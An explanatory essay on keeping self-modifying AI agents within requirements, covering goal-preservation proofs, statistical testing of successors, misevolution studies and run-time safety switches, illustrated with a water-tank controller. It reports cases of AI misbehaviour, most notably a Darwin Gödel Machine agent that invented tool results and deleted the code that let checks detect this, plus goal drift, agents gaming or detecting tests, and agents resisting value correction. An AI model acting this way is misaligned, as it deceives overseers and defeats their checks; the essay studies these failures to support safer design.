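In their main theorem, Everitt and colleagues prove by induction that if a realistic agent's initial program is optimal, every program it later adopts chooses actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the initial program would have chosen. The agent believes every percept has some chance of occurring, so adopting a successor that would act worse after even one percept has a lower expected value than keeping the current program, and an optimal program never does it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases value. Everitt and colleagues also cover agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

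Their theorem assumes that the agent's record of self-modifications affects neither utility nor the agent's beliefs about the environment. It also applies only to situations that the agent's own choices lead to. If a fault turned a command to close the inlet into a command to open it, the theorem would not cover how the successor behaves afterwards.

A realistic agent preserves its goal whether the goal is good or bad. If the designers forgot to require that households get water, the controller would resist their attempts to add that requirement. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a realistic agent might also switch off a procedure for learning better values or stop exploring its surroundings. Designers also cannot assume that an agent is realistic, since Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can create an incentive for hedonistic changes.

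### When the agent is only nearly rational

No controller for a real water system will choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but allows four kinds of imperfection. An agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily.

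The first of these causes the most trouble. Suppose engineers establish before release that the agent's choices are worth at most ε less than the best possible. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) δ at the start, because of discounting. The initial check therefore ensures only that γ^(*t*−1) δ ≤ ε, and the expected loss at step *t* can be as large as

min( ε / γ^(*t*−1), 1 / (1 − γ) ),

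where 1/(1 − γ) is the most utility that anyone could lose. For example, if γ is 0.99, the maximum is 100. If ε is 0.01, the engineers have shown that the agent starts within one ten-thousandth of that. Yet the permitted loss reaches about 1 by step 460 and the full 100 by step 920. With one step a day, the controller could adopt a successor that manages the tank well for two and a half years and then stops altogether. Discounted to the day of release, this failure costs less than ε, so it is within the error that the engineers accepted.

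This is the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do so badly. But they show that some agents come within a factor of γ of the bound, so the design-time check alone can't support a better guarantee. Checking again later would help because, by the paper's definition, an agent that passes the same test at step 500 has a loss of at most ε from that point on.

With the other three imperfections, the possible loss does not grow over time. An agent that optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge always chooses what seems best to it, so it never adopts a successor that it expects to do worse. The loss can still be large from the beginning. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can cause a loss of up to 2 out of a possible 100. If the agent's predictions of what it will observe next can be wrong by one percentage point at every step,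 the paper's bound on the loss is about 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

The model is pessimistic in that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and nobody can correct it. But the model also assumes a clear boundary between changing oneself and acting on the world. A real controller might affect its own future behaviour indirectly, such as by influencing the engineers who maintain it.

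These results may not apply to agents built on large language models, since nobody has shown that such agents choose within a known distance of the best action. Experiments are a better guide to how these agents treat their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether agents follow the goal in their instructions when earlier messages favour a different one. In one experiment, a model was supposed to maximize profit for 15 steps and then minimize emissions for 10, under pressure to abandon the current goal throughout. Models from different families varied widely in how well they switched goals, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts switched well. In another experiment, models took over a task from GPT-4o-mini, and more explicit instructions made some of them drift less from their assigned goal.

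These agents drifted from their goals without rewriting any code. The goal remained in their instructions, but a history of earlier actions was enough to weaken its influence. Because the change was in the mechanism, designers could not have prevented it by protecting the text of the goal.

### When a goal's terms come to mean something else

Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out an agent changing its percepts. In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A realistic agent would not do this, because it would then win fewer games. But it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened, since its utility function takes those reports as input.

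Omohundro noted in his talk that if a chess robot's goal is to increase the number in a register that counts its wins, it can add to the number without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. But a program can refer to the world only through some model of it, and a learning system may replace that model.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the resulting problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. Suppose a programmer defines an agent's goal as keeping a region at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal has not changed, but the agent can no longer work out which states satisfy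 it.

De Blanc's proposal is to translate the goal from the old model to the new one. Each model in his method has a finite number of states, along with probabilities for how actions change the state and what the sensors then show. A search looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and for a second map in the other direction. It chooses the pair with which each model best reproduces the other's predictions. The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

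*U*new(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) *U*old(*r*), summed over the old states *r*.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, has the goal of standing at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five cells. The translation gave the right-hand cell a value of 1 and the others 0, as intended. It also matched the new middle cell to each of the two old middle cells with a probability of about one half. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would have received a value of about 0.5, although the programmer never specified a value for such a cell.

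The corridor result was the best of ten search runs, which found several different solutions. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, and he leaves sensor replacement to future work. It therefore does not cover the tank controller's change from a gauge to an estimate.

Designers could avoid translation by defining the goal entirely in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reading is only a proxy for the result people want, and the agent may manipulate it. Defining "level" as whatever the float gauge shows would stop the controller from substituting its estimate, but the households' supply would then depend on a gauge that sometimes sticks. Deciding which measurement counts is a matter for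 validation, and the answer may change when engineers install better equipment.

### When self-improvement undermines learning

If a learned estimate replaces the gauge, the requirement also depends on whether the controller can still learn from its data after changing how it learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) identifies a "utility-learning tension", in which a change may raise the score the agent uses to judge changes but weaken the conditions under which learning is reliable.

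One of their examples is an agent that classifies inputs by the sign of a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree *d* can reproduce any set of yes-or-no labels on *d* + 1 different points. A polynomial of degree 364 could therefore match a year of daily records perfectly even if the labels were random, so a perfect match would be no evidence that the agent will classify the next day's record correctly.

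The largest number of points that a family of prediction rules can label in every possible way is the family's VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Let *G* be the set of all prediction rules that the agent could reach through the changes it would approve. The theorem states that *G* is learnable, with a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a finite number *K* such that

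VC(*G*) ≤ *K*.

The limit has to apply to the whole of *G*. Each version of the controller might be as simple as possible, using a single fixed rule. But if the controller can keep switching to new rules indefinitely, the set of rules it could reach might include one to fit any possible record.

Wang and colleagues prove this by applying standard learning theory to *G*, so the main novelty is the choice to study *G*. They assume that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the loss from any single prediction has an upper limit, and that the agent changes only one aspect of itself at a time unless the analysis covers the combined changes. A water controller does not meet the first assumption, which the "probably approximately correct" bounds discussed earlier also require. The theorem concerns the amount of data, not the computing time. An unlimited *G* does not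 mean that learning will fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often works far better than worst-case theory would predict, but that success does not provide a guarantee for every source of data.

To keep *G* within limits, they propose two conditions on changes. Before looking at any validation data, the designers fix a family of rules with a VC dimension of at most *K*. The agent may make a change only if the new rules stay inside this family and the error on the validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for chance differences between validation error and true error, and τ is the minimum improvement the designers require. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ, however many changes the agent tries. This also limits the number of accepted changes. If the initial error is 20 percent, the best possible is 5 percent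 and τ is 1 percentage point, the agent can make at most 15 accepted changes, so the controller would never reach its fortieth program by this route.

The rule requires a lot of data. The value of ε is proportional to

√( (*K* + log(1/δ)) / *n* ),

where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If the constant of proportionality is 1, *K* is 50 and δ is 0.05, reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 530,000 examples. A controller that records the level every second collects that many readings in about six days, but consecutive readings are far from independent.

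The rule must also stay in force when the agent modifies itself. Wang and colleagues say that whatever enforces the gates must either stay fixed, like the checker in the induction proof, or change only in ways that preserve the limit on *G*. They do not claim to have solved the problem of ensuring that it does.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to correcting a system after release. If a system's changes to itself let the family of reachable rules grow without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalize. For example, if engineers corrected 20 of the controller's decisions, a sufficiently flexible program could match all 20 and otherwise behave as before. The paper counts run-time guardrails among the signals that could lose their effect this way. That seems too broad, because a valve that closes by itself at 88 percent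 works whether or not the controller learns from it.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies agents in which a language model stays frozen while the prompts, tools and code around it change. It assumes that the distribution of users' tasks stays the same however the agent changes. Even then, an additional condition is needed before a guarantee that the measured reward improves also guarantees improvement in what users ideally want. If the tank controller's reward depended on its own estimate of the water level, that condition would have to limit how far the estimate can differ from the actual level.

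## Testing successors when proof is out of reach

A checker that requires proofs rejects every successor without one, however safe it would be in use. Engineers can test such a successor instead. For the tank, one test could be a simulated day with randomly chosen demand and pump faults. A program fails the test if the level leaves the 10 to 90 percent range, or if a household waits more than 5 seconds for water.

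### What a clean record shows

Suppose a program must fail on fewer than 1 day in 1,000. A program right at this limit passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, and engineers want that to be at most 5 percent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The engineers therefore need 2,995 tests without a failure. A worse program is even less likely to pass, so the same number is enough for every failure rate above the limit. If they decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need about 4,740.

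The 5 percent is the chance that a bad program passes. The chance that a program with a clean record is bad can be much higher, because it also depends on how many bad programs the system proposes. Suppose a controller proposes 1,000 rewrites, of which 990 fail on 1 day in 1,000 and 10 never fail. About 50 of the bad ones pass, along with all 10 good ones, so roughly five out of six programs with a clean record violate the requirement.

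A clean record also cannot show that a program always stays within the limits. A program that fails the households on slightly fewer than 1 day in 1,000 meets the stated requirement, but it still fails them about once every three years.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Some systems need far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted their work on the subject two decades earlier. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, a system runs for *T* hours without one with probability e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 5 percent with λ = 10⁻⁹ gives

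*T* = ln 20 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours,

or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would take 342 years.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at the level such software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers remove faults, still require too much testing. They found the same for fault-tolerant software, in which several separately written versions do the same job. That approach assumes that the versions fail independently. If each of two versions fails in 1 hour out of 100,000, independence implies that both fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1 percent of one version's failures also affect the other, both fail together once in 10 million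 hours. Showing by experiment that failures overlap so rarely would take the kind of testing that the second version was meant to avoid. The assumption of independence is especially doubtful when one AI system writes both versions.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered combining test results with other evidence, such as good development practice. They concluded that this raises the level of reliability one can justify, but not nearly enough. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still held that nobody could soundly demonstrate very high dependability before a system went into operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding level,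 but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Faster computers are of limited help. A simulator that ran a million hours of tank operation every second would get through 3 billion hours in 50 minutes, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated tank. Applying it to the real one would require showing that the simulator leaves out no failure that real pipes and pumps produce, even those that occur as rarely as once in a billion hours.

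### An error budget for repeated rewrites

The tank's requirement is modest enough to test, but the controller keeps changing, and each new program needs its own tests. Suppose engineers raise the number to 6,905 clean days, which gives a program at the limit only a 0.1 percent chance of passing. If each of 1,000 accepted rewrites has a 0.1 percent chance of being a wrong acceptance, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one error is

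1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

The remedy is to fix the total chance of error in advance and give each successive rewrite a smaller share of it. Let δ be the total, say 5 percent, and let the *k*th rewrite have the allowance

α*ₖ* = 6δ / (π²*k*²).

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the allowances for an endless series of rewrites add up to exactly δ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of ever accepting a bad program is at most δ, here 5 percent. This holds however many rewrites there are and whether or not the errors are independent.

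A clean record of *n* tests meets the allowance if 0.999ⁿ ≤ α*ₖ*. The last column of the table shows the chance that a program that fails on 1 day in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, passes all *n* tests.

| Rewrite tested | Allowed chance of error | Clean tests needed | Chance that the better program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04 percent | 3,492 | 71 percent |
| 10th | 0.0304 percent | 8,095 | 45 percent |
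| 100th | 0.000304 percent | 12,698 | 28 percent |
| 1,000th | 0.00000304 percent | 17,301 | 18 percent |

The number of tests grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of *k*. Testing the hundredth rewrite takes about three and a half hours on a simulator that simulates one day per second, but would take nearly 35 years on the real tank.

The count *k* must include the rewrites that fail their tests. If only accepted rewrites counted, the system could keep submitting bad programs at the same allowance until one passed by luck. If the allowance is 5 percent and 14 programs each have that chance of passing, at least one is more likely than not to pass.

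The budget protects the requirement partly by making change harder. If the engineers can run only 12,700 tests per rewrite, no program after the hundredth can qualify, however good it is.

### What the arithmetic assumes

All these numbers are valid only if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose a new program always fails in a drought, and droughts affect 1 day in 200 but never appear in the simulator. The program could pass a million tests and would still fail five times as often as the requirement allows.

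The system must also not adapt to the tests. If the controller keeps a record of the days on which earlier rewrites failed, it can write a program that handles those days but few others. Engineers can prevent this by freezing the program before drawing new test days at random. They also have to keep the program from altering the test or detecting that it is being tested. It might detect a test just from sensor readings that are too regular for a real gauge.

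### Benchmark scores in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial, so they replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with scores on programming benchmarks. Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines logs of its own benchmark results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

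After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of problems in real software projects. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive gained less. The improvements carried over to other settings. With a newer language model, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot's tasks, which it had never encountered.

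This is good evidence that the system made better coding agents, but each choice relied on few tests. On SWE-bench, a new agent attempted 10 tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. Only an agent that solved over 40 percent and ranked in the top two went on to 200 tasks. On 60 tasks, chance alone typically shifts the score of an agent whose true success rate is 40 percent by about 6 points. Such errors are tolerable in a search that keeps nearly every agent, but a water controller that replaced its only program on this evidence would often install a worse one.

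The score is also an average, so it doesn't show that an agent always meets a requirement. An agent could delete a user's files while solving a task and lose no points unless the task's tests checked for it. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which they kept in isolated environments, but they warn that repeated self-improvement could amplify flaws that the benchmark does not capture.

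In a smaller experiment, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem. The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run, including reports that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that avoided this. Their code inserted markers whenever an agent used a tool, and a hidden function checked whether the model had copied these markers into its own text. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the problem. Another scored the full 2 after two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the function could no longer detect them.

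Zhang and colleagues tested each agent on only three tasks in this experiment, but the agent could have passed 2,995 tests just as easily, because it had disabled what the tests relied on. Hiding the checking function reduced this kind of cheating but didn't prevent it, because the markers remained in code the agent could edit.

Later systems in this line mostly improve the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how productive its descendants are. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's main theorem is that a system that knew the true value of this measure could, under certain assumptions, simulate the Gödel machine. A real system has only estimates, and even the original Gödel machine would give up a requirement if doing so gained enough utility. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* reports that another system, Live-SWE-Agent,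 changes its own tools while it works. This leaves little opportunity to test each version before it acts.

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond programming and makes the procedure that generates modifications part of the editable program. This is self-programming at level three. Keeping the acceptance test where the agent cannot edit it becomes more important, since a small change to the agent's own code was enough to make the marker experiment go wrong.

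### Certificates for each change

Another line of work keeps the error budget and examines what statistics can certify. The system in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) may search for improvements by any method. Before adopting one, it freezes the candidate, reserves part of the budget and compares the candidate with the current program on fresh data. The original version used the 1/*k*² schedule above. The comparison code, the data and the record of how much of the budget has been used all sit in a protected layer that no candidate can change.

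Wu and colleagues prove that if each test is valid for its allowance, the chance of ever adopting a change that fails to improve the average score is at most δ. The guarantee applies to a fixed score and a fixed source of test cases. It does not imply that the system will find any improvements.

One experiment tested certificates on a problem where the true value of every change was known, which was choosing settings for a numerical integration method. It consisted of 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each. When the system accepted whatever did better in eight quick comparisons, 76.5 percent of the runs included at least one harmful change. With certificates, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with the same 5 percent allowance every time also made no errors and used fewer comparisons than the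 certificates.

In other simulations, where the evidence was weaker, the budget did reduce the share of runs with an error, from between 3 and 4 percent to at most 0.2 percent. But nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes that had no effect, and the runs ended with less improvement. For one modest improvement, the chance of passing fell from 29 percent with a constant allowance to under 5 percent at the tenth attempt. No valid test with the same amount of data could have raised that above 15 percent.

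The only certified change to a real learning system came in a run with an image classifier. A candidate with a lower learning rate beat the existing model by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 randomly drawn comparisons, and the system adopted it. The next candidate looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on the fresh comparisons, so the system kept the existing model. Wu and colleagues have since reclassified their earlier learning results as exploratory, because the published bounds did not support some of the reported acceptances. The two image classifier decisions are therefore the only remaining evidence about real learning, and they are too few to check whether the error rate holds over a long series.

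Whether a certificate covers a requirement depends on how the score is defined. Suppose a day scores 1 if the tank meets its requirements and 0 otherwise. The average score is then 1 minus the failure rate, so a certified improvement means a lower failure rate. If the first program's failure rate is within the limit, there is at least a 95 percent probability that every successor's is too. A score that mixes litres delivered with a penalty for floods would give no such assurance. Wu and colleagues note that their result does not limit rare, catastrophic losses.

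Requiring a successor to improve on its predecessor also takes many tests when failures are already rare. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 37,000 tests of each program, if the comparison allows a 5 percent chance of a false positive and has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Engineers who only need to show that the failure rate is below a fixed limit can run far fewer tests and require the program to pass them all.

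### Accepting some errors

Strict certificates can stop a system from improving at all. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several acceptance rules on agents that revised their own prompts, memory and workflow. They tested two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with five 30-round runs for each combination. Of the two rules they took from Wu and colleagues, one accepted no changes and the other accepted three in the whole experiment.

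Their own method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. This is easier to satisfy than a limit on the chance of accepting even one such change. When agents accepted every change that scored higher on validation data, an average of 45.59 percent of accepted changes brought no improvement on held-out test questions. With TRUST, that average was 2.78 percent, and the average final gain was the highest of any rule tested, at 24.84 percentage points.

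TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its results. In the main experiments, the researchers allowed up to 30 percent of accepted changes, on average, to lose 10 percentage points or more. A 9-point loss didn't count as an error, so five accepted changes could lose 45 points in total without any of them counting toward the 30 percent. For the tank, a single change could raise the failure rate from 1 day in 1,000 to almost 1 in 11 and still be acceptable. Designers could set a much smaller tolerance, but they would then need many more tests.

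TRUST also reuses a small pool of validation questions, so later changes may fit those questions without being better in general. The method corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when it reuses a question. The guarantee depends on the designers making this correction large enough, and Gao and colleagues leave open how to determine its size from data.

Validation tests that are reused or unrepresentative can be a serious weakness. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 percent but caused agents to miss 16.5 percent of improvements. The safeguards made agents more reluctant to change but no better at judging changes. Validation results agreed with performance on unseen episodes only about 56 percent of the time.

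### Requirements that nobody included in the score

A system can pass every test of its main task but no longer meet a requirement that the tests omit. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this in agents that changed their model parameters, memory, tools or workflow. They called such harmful changes "misevolution".

In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench and saved lessons from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, a system spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps it used to solve programming problems. The researchers then asked both to write harmful code, which neither process had involved. They also tried adding a short instruction, such as one telling the agent to treat memories as references and make up its own mind.

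| What changed | Measure on harmful requests | Before | After | After, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4 percent | 54.4 percent | 66.9 percent |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6 percent | 20.6 percent | 13.1 percent |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3 percent | 5.6 percent | 13.1 percent |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4 percent | 83.1 percent | 77.5 percent |

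The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and selected one. It tended to select more detailed answers, which were often more dangerous when the request was harmful. Models trained on data they had generated also became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training recovered only part of the loss.

The tool experiments are weaker evidence of decline. Across eight language models, agents that made and reused tools behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. But each of the 25 cases targeted a known type of vulnerability, and Shao and colleagues did not report how often the same models would have behaved unsafely without reusing tools.

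Another experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Tests at round 50 would have given no warning of this. Nobody had rewritten the agent's code, so an error budget that counted only code changes would have missed the shift, even though a new memory can change a system that learns from memory as much as new code can.

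Later studies mostly support these findings. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), attacks on agents in simulated household and web tasks succeeded more often soon after the agents began to learn from stored experience, even though all of it came from harmless tasks. No model returned to its initial level of safety. *SEABench* (2026) compared evolved and unevolved agents on 3,435 attempts each and counted 1,105 safety failures (32 percent) for the evolved agents and 833 (24 percent) for the unevolved ones. The evolved agents usually completed more tasks. *SEABench*'s developers had searched for histories that led to failure, so these rates do not estimate how often agents would fail in ordinary use.

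The obvious response is to test safety as well as performance at every change. *DoppelVet* (2026) describes a method that compares each candidate's safety with that of the program it would replace. Over ten generations, agents without the method made at least one harmful change from 47.41 percent of starting points. Agents with it did so from 0.86 percent, and kept 89.58 percent of their opportunities for safe improvement.

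These results depend on being able to recognize an unsafe program. Given a randomly chosen pair of one safe and one unsafe case, the method ranked them correctly 97 percent of the time in a grid environment but only 69 percent of the time in retail tasks that involved tools. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The results also cover only ten generations. If harmful changes continued at the rate of 0.86 percent per ten generations, about 58 percent of systems would make at least one within 1,000 generations.

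## Checking requirements while the system runs

Testing a successor before it takes over requires predicting how it will behave in use. A monitor that runs alongside the program can measure the water level directly and intervene when the level gets too close to a limit. This suits a controller that keeps rewriting itself, because the monitor doesn't need information about which program is running.

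### Moving evidence to run time

Engineers traditionally list the hazards a system could face, then build a way to detect, contain and recover from each one. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that this does not work for systems such as self-driving cars, whose surroundings are too unpredictable for a complete list. They cite an analysis that identified 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, which form 15,400 pairs that might occur together. For hazards that are hard to foresee, they describe a trend away from correctness at design time and towards monitoring a few essential properties while the system runs. A monitor that reads the tank's level can respond in the same way whether the level approaches 90 percent because of a bad program, a wrong forecast of demand or a night when nobody draws water.

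Sanz's group follows similar reasoning in ASys, its programme for moving adaptation to run time. In *Model-based Self-awareness Patterns for Autonomy*, Hernández Corbato (2013) gives the example of a robot that travels along corridors by keeping a fixed distance from the wall on its left. Feedback corrects the robot when it drifts, but the plan works only if there is a wall, so an open door on the left would probably make it fail. Designers can give the robot several plans and let it switch between them, but they must foresee the situations that call for each one.

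Both proposals partly keep the standard that designers must specify and verify value before use. Sifakis and Harel require engineers to develop the monitor and the fallback from models and to validate them properly, and someone has to decide before release which properties are essential. The standard therefore still applies to those properties, although engineers now verify the monitoring equipment instead of the AI system. The proposals do abandon the standard for properties that nobody monitors, and it is fair to ask what users are relying on for those when they first switch the system on.

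### A verified switch and a simple fallback

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in 2001. It combines an unverified complex controller, a verified simple controller, and a verified switch that selects which one operates the machinery. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

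In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast program behind an interface that lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. When it finishes, a verified routine checks that each adjacent pair is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the items instead. For 10,000 items, the check takes 9,999 comparisons, while the slow program may need about 50 million. The combined system sorts correctly whatever the fast program does, and it takes no longer than the time limit plus the time for the check and the slow sort.

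This differs from running several separately written versions of a program and hoping they do not fail together. According to Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha found that splitting development effort between diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions matters most.

A control system often cannot check whether a command is correct. For example, nobody can tell whether opening the inlet at 3 a.m. was the right decision until the morning's demand is known. But the switch can check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. It rejects the command if recovery might fail and otherwise allows it, even though the command may turn out to be wrong. Sifakis and Harel describe Simplex as shutting the system down when it detects a hazard, but in Sha's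 account the simple controller can keep the system running.

Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle. Sha argues that the simpler one can be trusted because its control laws are well understood and have been in use for over 25 years, so the guarantee relies partly on a track record.

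The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor repeatedly radioed the unconscious pilot to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this without anyone having verified the pilot's decisions, because it only had to predict whether the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

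### Why the tank's switch must act at 78 percent

Suppose the switch reads the tank's level once a second, and the inlet valve takes five seconds to close after receiving a command. If the switch waited until the level reached 90 percent, the tank would already be certain to exceed the limit whenever water was still coming in. Let *r* be the fastest rate at which the level can rise, τ the time between readings and *d* the time the valve takes to close. The switch must close the inlet at any reading of at least

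90 − *r*(τ + *d*) = 90 − 2 × (1 + 5) = 78 percent.

In the worst case, one reading is just below 78, say 77.9, so the switch does nothing. By the next reading the level has risen to 79.9, and the switch sends the command. While the valve closes, the level rises another 10 points and stops at 89.9.

The same reasoning gives a threshold of 22 percent for the lower limit. At that threshold, the fallback has to close the outlet, because opening the inlet helps only if water comes in faster than the households use it. The table shows how these thresholds change if both valves are faster or slower.

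| Time for a valve to close | Switch closes the outlet at | Switch closes the inlet at | Range left to the complex controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14 percent | 86 percent | 72 points |
| 5 seconds | 22 percent | 78 percent | 56 points |
| 10 seconds | 32 percent | 68 percent | 36 points |
| 19 seconds | 50 percent | 50 percent | None |

With five-second valves, the guarantee prevents the complex controller from using 24 of the 80 points in the permitted range, and with 19-second valves, the controller cannot operate anywhere in that range.

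Engineers can prove before release that the switch works. In the notation used earlier for outcome requirements, *h*(π, *w*) is the history that results when program π runs in surroundings *w*. Let *S*(π) be the same program running behind the switch, and let *R* contain every history in which the level stays between 10 and 90 percent. The engineers prove that

*h*(*S*(π), *w*) belongs to *R* for every *w* in *W* and every program π.

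This covers every program, including the controller's fortieth program, which nobody has written yet. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. The fixed proof checker also covers all successors, but it rejects any program without a proof. The switch lets any program run and overrides it only near the limits, so even a neural network that nobody can analyse can control the tank.

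The proof is about the switch and a model of the tank, so it applies to the real tank only if the level starts between 22 and 78 percent, each valve closes within five seconds, water has no other way in or out, and the gauge is accurate. If the gauge can be wrong by *e* points, the upper threshold has to drop to 78 − *e*. If the water company fits a pump that raises the level by 3 points a second, the worst case becomes 77.9 + 3 + 15 = 95.9 percent, even though the switch works as designed.

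Designers can have the system check for some of these failures. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends stating assumptions at design time that are sufficient for the requirement to hold and that the system can check efficiently at run time. For the tank, two successive readings more than 2 points apart would show that the assumed limit on the rate is false. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) applies a related idea to Simplex by adding a monitor for uncertainty, so that either the monitor or the usual envelope can trigger the switch. Such a warning can still come too late. If the new pump first runs at full speed when the tank is at 77.9 percent, the next reading, 80.9, reveals the problem but leaves less than the five seconds the valve needs. The designers would have needed to set a lower threshold from the start.

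### Finding the boundary in harder cases

The tank is a simple case because a single number describes its condition. For most machines, the switch has to depend on several quantities together. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that satisfy a constraint now from the smaller set of states from which the system can keep satisfying it. For example, a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit the wall yet, but it can't avoid hitting it.

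One of their examples is a spacecraft approaching an obstacle. Let *D* be its distance in metres and *v* its speed in metres per second, and suppose it can brake by at most 1 metre per second each second. It can stop in time if

2*D* − *v*² ≥ 0.

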